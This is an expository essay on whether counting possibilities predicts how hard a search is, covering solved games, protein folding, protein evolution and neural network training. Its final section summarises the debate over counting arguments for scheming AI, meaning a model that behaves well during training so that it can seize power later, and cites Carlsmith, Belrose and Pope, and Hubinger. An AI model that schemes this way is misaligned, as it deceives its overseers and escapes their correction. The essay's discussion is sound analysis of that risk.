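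Othello was harder to forecast. Allis called the chance of a solution in the near future "extremely remote", and thought one might come in the following decades only if somebody found an unknown structure in the game. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed the field again. According to Hsu, predictions from around that time were that awari, checkers and Othello would all be solved by 2010. Only Othello was still unsolved by then.

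Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported that perfect play leads to a draw. He ran a modified version of an existing Othello program on a large computer cluster, without discovering any rule that decides positions immediately. His search covered far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted. So Allis was too pessimistic about ordinary search, and the later forecast was at least 13 years too early.

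### Which count predicts better?

Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the number of lines of play matters more than the number of positions in determining whether people can solve a game. They also suggested that brute force works best when there are few positions, as in nine men's morris, while methods that use knowledge of the game work best when there are relatively few lines of play, as in gomoku. They expected games with many of both to be unsolvable by any method of the time.

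Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, disputed this. Of the eight solved games they considered, Qubic was solved first, in 1980, although five of the others have far fewer positions. Awari was solved last, although it should have been solvable by any method. They proposed using the number of positions for which a solution has to store a move instead. This was 2,929 for Qubic, 138,790 for gomoku and almost 10¹² for awari. This number fits the dates better, but nobody knows it until they have solved the game, or at least found a method that might solve it.

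A rank correlation between the games' sizes and the dates when people solved them gives a rough answer. A value of 1 would mean that people solved the games in order of size, smallest first. Hsu lists 18 games. The results below leave out one game whose solution date is unclear and tie six unsolved games for last place.

| Games compared | Positions | Lines of play |
|---|---|---|
| Heule and Rothkrantz's eight solved games | −0.18 | 0.08 |
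| 17 games, solved and unsolved | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The same, without gomoku, renju and Qubic | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Size barely predicts the order in which the eight solved games were solved, but it is better at separating solved games from unsolved ones. Across the full list, the number of lines of play is a better predictor than the number of positions, as van den Herik and colleagues concluded, but this result depends on three games that threat sequences helped to solve. Without those games, the number of positions predicts slightly better, and both correlations are high. This fits Takizawa's comment that the difficulty of solving a game depends largely on its number of positions if the game has no special shortcut.

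These numbers deserve little weight. There are only seventeen games, several of them closely related, and researchers chose them partly because they looked solvable. The dates also depend on how many people worked on each game and what computers they had. Allis thought that Chinese chess programs lagged behind chess programs mainly because fewer people had worked on them. Games with simple solutions, such as Nim, aren't interesting enough to become popular, so the list leaves out large games of this kind. Their absence probably makes size look like a better predictor than it is.

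Comparing two games of similar size avoids some of these problems. Gardner's minichess uses ordinary chess pieces on a 5 × 5 board and has about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions, 55 times fewer than checkers. In *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*, Mhalla and Prost (2013) proved that the game is a draw, mostly using laptops, and their proof is short enough for a person to check. By their account, checkers had taken hundreds of computers more than a decade. The 55-fold difference in size would not have predicted this difference in effort. Minichess was easier because the pawns soon block each other, leaving the pieces little room, and because most departures from the main line lose quickly.

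### Poker and Stratego

In poker and Stratego, players have information their opponents can't see. Stratego is a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. It has far fewer positions than Go, but computers took nine years longer to beat the best humans at it.

The number of possibilities for what an opponent is hiding explains some of the delay. The best poker programs reason about every hand the opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they were unusable for Stratego. The number of possible hands matters more for these methods than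 the 10¹⁶⁴ states of no-limit poker, many of which differ only by a small change in a bet, such as 501 chips instead of 500.

According to Thorsten Jungblut, who owns the Stratego website Gravon, many players thought no program would ever compete with good humans. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) quotes him saying so after its program, DeepNash, reached the top three on his site, though DeepNash was still not the best player in the world.

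Sokota and colleagues then built a program called Ataraxos. It learns by playing against itself, and during a game it samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces instead of considering them all. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial research on Stratego had cost millions without producing a program that could beat the best humans. The game and its number of positions were the same, so the roughly thousandfold saving came from better methods and a faster simulator.

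Training a strong program with little computing power is no longer unusual for games of this kind. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game with hidden information and an enormous number of positions. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

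## Protein folding and evolution: two counting arguments in biology

Unlike forecasts about Go based on the game's size, two counting arguments in biology concern searches that had already succeeded, so both counts must leave something out. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them all, although proteins routinely fold into it. In the same year the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury argued that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them by random mutation, even though living things are full of them.

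### Levinthal's argument

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, called its native state. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen found that proteins can refold without help after being unfolded. He proposed that the native state is the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one.

*Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the usual calculation. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links. If each link can take three shapes, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and specifying one of them takes 158 bits. At 10¹³ shapes a second, the chain would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all. Real proteins fold in microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*.

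The exact assumptions hardly affect the conclusion that a protein cannot fold by trying every shape. Levinthal originally allowed 100 shapes per amino acid. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, allow only two shapes and a trillionth of a second per try, but a chain of 100 amino acids would still need tens of billions of years to try every combination.

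According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, Levinthal thought that nearby amino acids form stable contacts early on and that these guide the rest of the chain, so the protein does not search at random. He also concluded that the native state might be where this path ends rather than the most stable shape.

### A small bias towards the right shape

Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance a protein chain needs to fold. In their model, each link is either correct or incorrect, with two incorrect shapes for every correct one. An incorrect link becomes correct at a rate k₁, which they set at a billion per second, and a correct link becomes incorrect at a rate k₀. The links change independently.

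Suppose that an incorrect shape costs extra energy U. The ratio of the two rates is then

r = k₀/k₁ = 2e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of heat motion at temperature T. With no energy cost, r is 2. As the cost rises, correct links go wrong less often.

In the long run, each link is correct for a share 1/(1 + r) of the time, so all n links are correct together for a share 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. While they are all correct, the chain leaves that state nk₀ times a second. It must enter the state as often as it leaves, so the average gap between visits, which is also roughly the average time to find the state, is

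(1 + r)ⁿ / (nk₀).

For 100 links, the formula gives these times:

| Energy cost of an incorrect link | Share of time a link is correct | Bits, allowing for the bias | Average time to fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 158 | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 kT | 58% | 80 | 380,000 years |
| 2 kT | 79% | 35 | 1 second |
| 3 kT | 91% | 14 | 1.3 microseconds |

(The first time is longer than Levinthal's because the model changes shape less often than 10¹³ times a second.)

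Every row has the same 3¹⁰⁰ shapes and one target. The third column measures the target in bits against the base distribution that the energy penalty produces, and these bits do track the folding time. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who picks a non-uniform distribution brings their own intelligence into the problem. Here the distribution comes from physics, although someone still has to work out what it is.

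The model leaves a lot unexplained. The folding time still grows exponentially with length. With an energy penalty of 2 kT, each extra link multiplies it by about 1.27 instead of 3, so a chain of 200 links would take nearly 400 years. A chain of 100 links would keep its correct shape for only about 40 trillionths of a second, because the links don't hold one another in place. Zwanzig and colleagues used the model to show that a modest bias removes the paradox, and did not expect it to describe real proteins.

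### Funnels and barriers

Many biophysicists picture folding as movement down a funnel. Height represents a shape's free energy, and the width at each height represents the number of shapes with that energy. A huge number of loose shapes lie near the rim, and the native state is at the bottom. Heat jostles the chain at random, but on average the chain drifts downwards, so it can start anywhere and take any of a vast number of routes. The slope does the same job as the dial on the switch panel. Dips in the side of the funnel are partly folded shapes in which the chain can get stuck.

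Ivankov and Finkelstein argue that a funnel alone does not solve the paradox. Proteins fold even when the native and unfolded states are equally stable, so there is no overall slope to follow. A barrier then separates the two states, because the chain loses much of its freedom to move before new contacts provide enough energy to compensate. They calculate that without the barrier, a chain of about 100 amino acids would fold within a microsecond. Real chains spend nearly all their folding time in failed attempts to cross the barrier.

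Their solution treats the folded part as a droplet that grows as amino acids join it. Those inside the droplet have all their contacts, while those on its surface lack some. The height of the barrier therefore depends on the surface, which grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of amino acids, L. The folding time is about

10 nanoseconds × e^(cL^(2/3)),

where c lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and is higher for more tangled shapes. For 100 amino acids this gives anything from half a millisecond to 12 days when the two states are equally stable. In living conditions, the extra stability of the native state can make folding up to 100,000 times faster. With c = 1, doubling the chain to 200 multiplies the folding time by about 300,000. It multiplies Levinthal's number of shapes by 5 × 10⁴⁷.

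### Counting larger pieces

In a rival to the funnel picture, proteins fold one piece at a time, in a fixed order. The pieces, called foldons, are typically 20 to 30 amino acids long. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence. Researchers load a protein with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let it fold in conditions where ordinary hydrogen can replace the deuterium. Parts that fold early keep more deuterium because folding shields them from this exchange. In the proteins cytochrome c and ribonuclease H, the parts always folded in the same order.

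Foldons would shorten Levinthal's search in the same way that clicking dials shorten the search for the combination of Simon's safe. Suppose that 100 links form five groups of 20, and that each group becomes stable as soon as it reaches its correct shape. The search then covers at most 5 × 3²⁰ shapes, or about 17 billion, which takes less than two milliseconds at the speed Levinthal assumed.

Bustamante and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved. They doubt the funnel picture because so many routes should lead to many traps, but the evidence for a strict folding order comes from a limited set of proteins. *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics* supports multiple routes, citing experiments and detailed simulations in which no two chains fold in exactly the same way. Either account explains why the number of possible shapes is a bad guide to folding time.

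Counting larger pieces can give a better measure of difficulty. Ivankov and Finkelstein describe a calculation that counts only the ways to pack a protein's helices and strands together. A chain of 100 amino acids has at most about seven helices and strands, which gives roughly 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ arrangements. At 10 nanoseconds each, trying them all would take 12 days, in line with the upper limit from the droplet theory. They don't claim that proteins actually try every arrangement. Rose, in *Protein folding*, also thinks the paradox disappears if one starts from helices and strands instead of a random chain.

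Such a count can be misleading. An earlier one grouped the shapes of a 100-residue protein into about 10⁷ broad layouts, and the resulting model predicted real folding times well. But when Stefan Wallin and Hue Sun Chan simulated the search with explicit chains, they found that a random search for the right layout was about as hopeless as Levinthal's search for the right shape.

Among real proteins, size does help predict folding time. Ivankov and Finkelstein report a correlation of 0.69 between the logarithms of measured times and those of a theoretical estimate based mainly on length. Longer chains have more possible shapes, so this supports the weaker claim that problems with rarer targets are usually harder. The correlation rises to 0.87 for 107 proteins with a measure that also accounts for how far apart touching amino acids are along the chain. This helps because proteins of the same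 length can have very different folding times, and those with mostly local contacts fold faster.

### Hard sequences and natural ones

Mathematicians have proved that finding the most stable shape is hard even in simple models of a protein. In the hydrophobic-polar model, which *An ant colony optimisation algorithm* describes, each amino acid is a bead of one of two kinds, H (which avoids water) or P (which does not). The chain lies on a grid and may not cross itself. Its energy falls by one for each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. *A hybrid approach to protein folding problem integrating constraint programming* notes that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm works for every sequence unless P = NP.

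Proteins nevertheless fold in seconds. This is consistent with the proof, which only requires some sequences to be hard, and evolution had no reason to keep those. In many possible sequences, a contact that lowers the energy in one place prevents a good contact elsewhere, which physicists call frustration. *Folding of a LysM Domain* states that evolution selected sequences in which the native-state contacts support one another. In such proteins, according to *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, similar shapes also tend to have similar energies, which is the regularity that a local search depends on.

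Simulations separate this effect from the number of shapes. Ivankov and Finkelstein cite work from 1994 in which model chains quickly reached their most stable shape if it was clearly more stable than the alternatives. Chains of the same length on the same grid have the same number of possible shapes, whether or not their sequence gives them that stability margin. In one well-known simulation, a 27-bead chain first collapsed into a loose ball, then searched slowly at random among far fewer shapes than the full count, and finally folded fast.

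The folding time predicted by the droplet formula grows faster than any polynomial, so very large or tangled domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit) would take weeks or longer to fold. Ivankov and Finkelstein report that roughly spherical domains of more than 500 amino acids do not occur, and that longer proteins consist of several domains, which can fold almost independently. Natural proteins are therefore a biased sample of the possible ones, much as researchers chose the solved games partly because they looked solvable.

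A protein can also function without reaching its most stable shape. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is less stable in its working shape than when unfolded. It folds with the help of an extra segment of chain, which it then loses, and a high energy barrier keeps it from unfolding again.

### Predicting the shape

*Emergence* (2025), a review of how complex behaviour arises from simple parts, separates two protein folding problems. The first is to predict a protein's native state from its sequence, which AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can now largely do. The second is to explain how the chain reaches that state so quickly. Bustamante and colleagues call AlphaFold a black box that explains little about the second problem and does not explain why only some sequences fold.

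AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape using what it learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, without working through the possible shapes. A public database now holds nearly 250,000 such structures, and the same few patterns of helices and strands recur throughout it. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there probably touch.

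AlphaFold's success on natural proteins is good evidence that a program can pick one shape out of an astronomical number by learning regularities from past cases. But the program's running time does not include the decades experimenters spent finding those cases, or the billions of years evolution had spent producing sequences that fold. The success therefore does not show that the shape of an arbitrary sequence is easy to predict, and it does not contradict the hardness proofs. It also gives no reason to think that the molecule and the program find the shape in the same way.

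### Words and their neighbours

Salisbury's argument is about the number of possible protein sequences. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins 100 amino acids long. By common estimates, fewer than 10⁵⁰ protein molecules have ever existed. If only a few sequences could do a particular job, random draws would have had no realistic chance of finding one.

John Maynard Smith replied in 1970 that evolution does not need to draw at random from the whole space. It needs useful sequences that single changes can connect. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, retell his analogy, a game in which a player changes one letter at a time and must always have a real word:

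WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

*Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* gives Maynard Smith's condition that a working protein must have at least one neighbour, a single mutation away, that is as good or better in some environment. If the protein has m neighbours, the share of them that qualify must exceed 1/m. For a protein of 100 amino acids, each of which can change into any of the other 19 kinds, m is 1,900. The share among neighbours can be far higher than the share in the whole space, and he thought it almost certainly was.

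English words are an example of this. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four letters, and a Scrabble dictionary accepts roughly 4,000 of them, or just under 1 per cent. Each string has 100 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, so if words were scattered at random, each would have about one neighbour that was also a word. WORD has at least twelve, including CORD, WARD and WORK. Shuffling the words among the strings would leave N and K the same, but it would rarely be possible to turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time and making a word at each step.

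Buchholz, Zeil and Pleiss (2018) note in *The scale-free nature of protein sequence space* that a protein often still works after one or two random mutations. Beyond about ten, the effect of each mutation depends heavily on the others. This supports Maynard Smith's view of close neighbours, but is much weaker evidence on whether long paths exist between very different proteins. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* points out that researchers have few tools for tracing such paths.

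A path can also exist but be hard to cross. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* gives the example of OPUS, ONUS, ANUS, ANTS and ARTS, a valid path with few other words nearby. A population that mutates at random can hardly cross it, whereas the path from WORD to GENE runs through a region with many words. So connection matters more than rarity, but the number of neighbours along the path matters too.

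### How many random proteins work?

Salisbury's argument also depends on K, which experimenters can estimate for simple functions. For *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Keefe and Szostak made about 6 × 10¹² random 80-amino-acid proteins and looked for any that bound ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so that they could copy the successful ones. They passed the collection over a column coated with ATP, kept what stuck, copied it and repeated the process.

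After eight rounds of selection, 6.2 per cent of the collection bound to the column. These included four new kinds of ATP-binding protein, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random sequences binds ATP. Specifying an ATP-binding sequence therefore takes about 37 bits, compared with 346 for one exact sequence of 80 amino acids. On their estimate, about 10⁹³ sequences of this length bind ATP.

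The estimate is uncertain. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, observes that the early survivors seem to have used the attached RNA to help them bind, so 10¹¹ proteins without it might not include one that works. Other authors put the figure at one in 10¹². A factor of ten changes the target by only 3.3 bits, which is small compared with the gap between 37 and 346 bits.

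More importantly, binding ATP is an easy task for a protein. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* argues that enzymes, which have to hold and alter other molecules precisely, are much rarer, and that no fully random library of proteins has produced one with such tight requirements. *Selection and evolution of enzymes* describes a partial exception, in which researchers obtained new enzymes that join pieces of RNA by starting from a natural protein structure and randomising parts of it. The evidence that random sequences can act as enzymes is stronger for RNA. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that about one random RNA sequence in 10¹² or 10¹³ contains a working example of certain RNA enzymes.

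### When evolution takes exponential time

A larger target does not always make a random search practical. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how the time evolution takes to find a new function depends on the length of the gene. In their basic model, a DNA sequence changes one letter at a time. Any sequence close enough to a particular ideal sequence has the function, and all others are equally useless.

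Suppose the gene has 1,000 letters and needs to match the ideal in at least half of them. An enormous number of sequences would qualify. But each letter can be one of four, so a random sequence matches in only about 250 places, and the chance that it matches in 500 or more is about one in 10⁶⁴. Bacteria have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations. Even with 10³⁰ bacteria in each generation, roughly the number alive today, there would have been only 10⁴⁴ tries.

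Starting close to the target barely helps a single search. When 490 of 1,000 letters match, the next mutation hits a wrong letter 51 per cent of the time and corrects it in a third of those cases, so it has a 17 per cent chance of correcting a letter and a 49 per cent chance of spoiling one. The sequence therefore tends to drift away from the target until it has about 250 matches, where gains and losses balance. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the average search time grows exponentially with length if the target requires more than a quarter of the letters to match, and only polynomially if a quarter is enough. Exchanging genetic material between sequences speeds up the search at most in proportion to the length, which is too little to remove the exponential growth.

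They proposed a way round this, which they call regeneration. Genomes often duplicate genes, and a spare copy can change without harming the original. If a genome keeps producing copies that are ten letters away from the target in the example above, about one copy in 50,000 will reach it before drifting away. Most copies fail, but each new one starts just as close to the target. If that starting distance is fixed, the number of copies needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the gene.

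All this assumes that sequences outside the target are equally bad, like wrong settings on the panel without a dial. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, analyses the opposite case with a lock of 23 lettered wheels. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to get a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it is right, the phrase appears in about a minute and a half on average. Even if the wheels can only become fixed in one particular order, it takes about ten minutes. (Richard Dawkins used a similar phrase to explain natural selection, and Zwanzig and colleagues took from him the idea of a biased search for proteins.)

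Real evolution lies somewhere between these cases. Only some half-finished functions are useful, and selection has to preserve gains faster than mutation destroys them. Regeneration also needs a related gene to copy, which the first proteins did not have. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that random sequences could have supplied some early functions if those functions were common enough, but think this can work only for short sequences.

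## Neural network training: small targets that are easy to hit

Training a neural network is also a search for a tiny target in an enormous space. People can rerun, alter and measure this search, unlike the searches in protein folding or evolution.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to tell cats from dogs, a program runs the formula on labelled photographs, calculates the average error (the loss) and changes the weights to reduce it. Each setting of the weights is a candidate, and the target is the set of candidates with a low enough loss. Pythia 31M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI, has 31 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, it has about 10 to the power of 150 million settings. The largest models have many thousands of times as many weights.

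Training is also hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-unit network can fit a given set of examples. Yet EleutherAI trained the much larger Pythia 31M in 143,000 steps.

The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most programs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these slopes from a few examples at a time. This is a local search, but each step uses a lot of information about the loss. Because the formula for the loss is known, the program can calculate all 31 million slopes with a few times the computation needed to calculate the loss once. A black-box search would need 31 million tries to get the same information, nudging one weight at a time.

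### Why extra weights can help

Larger neural networks are often easier to train than smaller ones, even when they are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training examples. Each extra weight multiplies the number of candidates, N, so a larger N does not necessarily make training harder.

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) gives a simple reason why very large networks are easy to train. Suppose the last layer before the output has at least as many units as there are training examples. The searcher sets all the earlier weights at random and never changes them. The network's answer to each example is then a weighted sum of the outputs of that layer's units. With three examples and three units, fitting the examples means solving three linear equations in three unknowns. These nearly always have a solution, so almost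 any setting of the earlier weights will do. Gaussian elimination finds the solution, as it did for XORSAT. However, a network this large would overfit, doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones.

Good settings can be easy to reach even when they take up almost none of the space. With four units and three examples, the solutions form a line in a four-dimensional space. A line has no volume, so a random draw would never land exactly on it, but following the slope leads straight to it. Similarly, a sheet of paper stretched across a room from wall to wall and floor to ceiling takes up almost none of the room, but anyone who walks the length of the room has to go through it.

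Larsen et al. (2022), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, found something similar in real networks. They restricted training to a randomly chosen flat slice of the weight space. Training almost never reached the desired loss if the slice had too few dimensions, and almost always did above a fairly sharp threshold, which was a small fraction of the number of weights. A slice with so few dimensions would usually miss a target that was small in every direction, so the region of low-loss weights must extend far in many directions.

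*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent, training all the layers together, can fit the training examples perfectly in polynomial time if no two examples are too alike and the network is wide enough. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly, so the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights hardly change during training, and the search is much like solving linear equations.

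The early theorems required impractically wide networks. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) requires the number of hidden units to grow with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about 10¹⁸ units before including the other factors in the formula. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proves a similar guarantee in which the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

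Experimenters can test whether extra units help by training one network, the student, on examples labelled by another, the teacher. A student as wide as its teacher could in principle match it exactly, but in practice students seem to need extra units. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) describes its results with students of different widths as consistent with this. The best width varied between teachers, even among teachers with the same design.

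Extra dimensions may also remove local minima, which are points where the loss rises in every direction. Among millions of directions, at least one nearly always leads down. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023), a blog post, makes this kind of argument for why large networks seem to have almost no local minima. If each of 100 directions independently had an even chance of leading down, only one in 2¹⁰⁰ points with zero gradient would be a local minimum. This argument is rough because real directions are not independent.

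Gradient descent still fails when the slopes carry almost no information about the solution. One example is a problem where the correct label depends on whether an unknown subset of the input digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, as in an XORSAT equation. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the slopes in this problem barely depend on which digits are in the subset, and that training made no progress once the inputs had about 30 digits.

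### One in 10 to the power of 360 million

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how small a target training hits. They start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its outputs on a set of test inputs have changed by more than a set limit. The usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They record the distance moved and repeat the process in other directions. The distances outline a region of networks that behave almost identically. In n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance in each direction.

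The power n makes this average very hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1 per cent further counts about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A random sample almost never includes the longest directions, so the simple estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. To choose these directions, they used records that common training programs already keep.

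"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates that the chance of drawing the trained Pythia 31M from the distribution of its starting weights is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. It compares this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. The probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Random drawing would therefore need about 2 to the power of 1.2 billion tries, while training gained more than 8,000 bits per step on average.

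Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate this rough estimate is, but their method tends to make the target look smaller than it is. The figure of 39 bits per weight is higher than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. This is possible because training moves some weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

The target is also narrower than the one in Yudkowsky's measure. It contains only networks that behave almost exactly like this one and lie in the same region of the space. Many other networks may predict text equally well, so reaching any network at least this good must take fewer bits of optimisation, perhaps far fewer.

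### Which network does training find?

A network may fit every training example and still be useless on new ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that ordinary networks could fit photographs with randomly assigned labels, which leave nothing general to learn. Since the target contains both good and bad networks, we need to ask which of them training finds, separately from how much computation the search takes.

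Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks to tell odd from even on 10,000 handwritten digits, then tested them on 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) ways to label the new digits odd or even, and they assumed that a large enough network could fit the training digits and give any of these labellings. If all the labellings were equally likely, more than half of the trained networks would get between 47 and 53 digits wrong. In a million training runs, the networks got an average of 1.88 digits wrong, and a few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the runs.

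Mingard and colleagues then estimated the result of drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fitted the training digits. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability, with an average of 1.61 errors. So the volume of weights behind a labelling was a good guide to how often training reached it. One weakness is that the estimate relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because nobody could draw enough random networks to check the result directly.

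The volume hypothesis is that neural networks generalise because those that do take up much more of the weight space than those that fit the same training examples but don't. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested it in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) using "guess and check", which means drawing all the weights at random until a network fits every training example. This is practical only for very small training sets. A network that labelled two kinds of image at random would fit 16 images about once in 65,536 tries, and each extra image would double the number of tries needed. On these small sets, guess and check did about as well on new images as SGD, which is evidence for the hypothesis.

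*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the network's design, because random weights in ordinary networks usually produce simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training examples tends to fit new ones. The result held when the loss was calculated differently, but disappeared when the ordinary network was replaced with one whose design wasn't biased toward simple functions.

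Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from unusually large weights, which made it almost stop learning as soon as it fitted the examples. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD started this way scored 83.6 per cent on new images, compared with 82.8 per cent for guess and check. From standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3 per cent, while guess and check did about as well as before. In this small experiment, volume accounts for most of the improvement over the 50 per cent that coin tosses would score, but SGD also adds a good deal.

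Peleg and Hein also made the networks wider, which enlarged the search space. The target fraction, the share of random settings that fitted the training images, stayed the same, and so did the accuracy of guess and check, but the accuracy of SGD rose. When they made the networks deeper, random settings fitted the training images less often, guess and check did worse on new images, and SGD did no better or did worse.

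Theorists have not settled how width and depth affect guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves nearly the opposite pattern for a simplified kind of network, where guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the experiments as seemingly contradictory, because guess and check generalised poorly in one set while methods from molecular dynamics suggested the opposite.

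*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that if a small network could explain the data, random weights that fit the data will generalise, given enough examples. Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units, with about 10 million weights, and a network only ten units wide would be enough. We can copy the small network into ten units of each layer and set the weights leading into those units from the rest of the large network close to zero. This restricts about 100,000 weights. The other 99 per cent can take any value, because they only affect units whose signals don't reach the output. A vast number of large networks therefore contain a copy of each small network that explains the data. With enough examples, these take up far more volume than the networks that fit the examples but generalise badly.

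In their theorem, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the size of the small network times the width and depth of the large one, instead of with the large one's full capacity. The guarantee still weakens as the large network gets wider, so it does not explain why SGD did better in wider networks.

The volumes also depend on the training data. A network trained on a large dataset also fits a small part of that dataset, and it generalises better than a network trained only on the small part. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that training on the small part never finds the better network because it takes up less volume than other networks that fit the same data. Adding more data rules out many of the networks that take up more volume.

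### Counting schemers

Some arguments about dangerous AI systems also depend on which solution training will find within a target. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that many final goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and one that wanted to prove theorems would both benefit from passing their tests first. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high scores, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

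Carlsmith did not rely on this strict version, because training does not pick goals uniformly at random. He preferred a looser one, in which there are so many ways to be a schemer that scheming is worth taking seriously unless something about training rules it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed AIs trained by ordinary methods.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to do something fairly specific on new data, they wrote, while one that overfits can do almost anything, so there are more ways to overfit and we should expect training to produce networks that do. Because training usually produces networks that generalise, they concluded that counting arguments give no evidence for scheming. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps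 0.1 per cent or less.

The parody succeeds against anyone who counts functions to measure difficulty. If every labelling of the handwritten digits were equally likely, we would expect about 50 mistakes in 100, but the trained networks made fewer than two.

Evan Hubinger, who had made a counting argument for deceptive AI before Carlsmith, replied that one should count programs or weights instead of functions. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. A simple rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs follow it. A memorised list that takes 600 bits leaves 400 free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ programs contain it. This count predicts that networks will generalise, so Belrose and Pope's parody does not refute it. Madhow and Wang's theorem and the measurements by Mingard and colleagues also suggest that networks will generalise.

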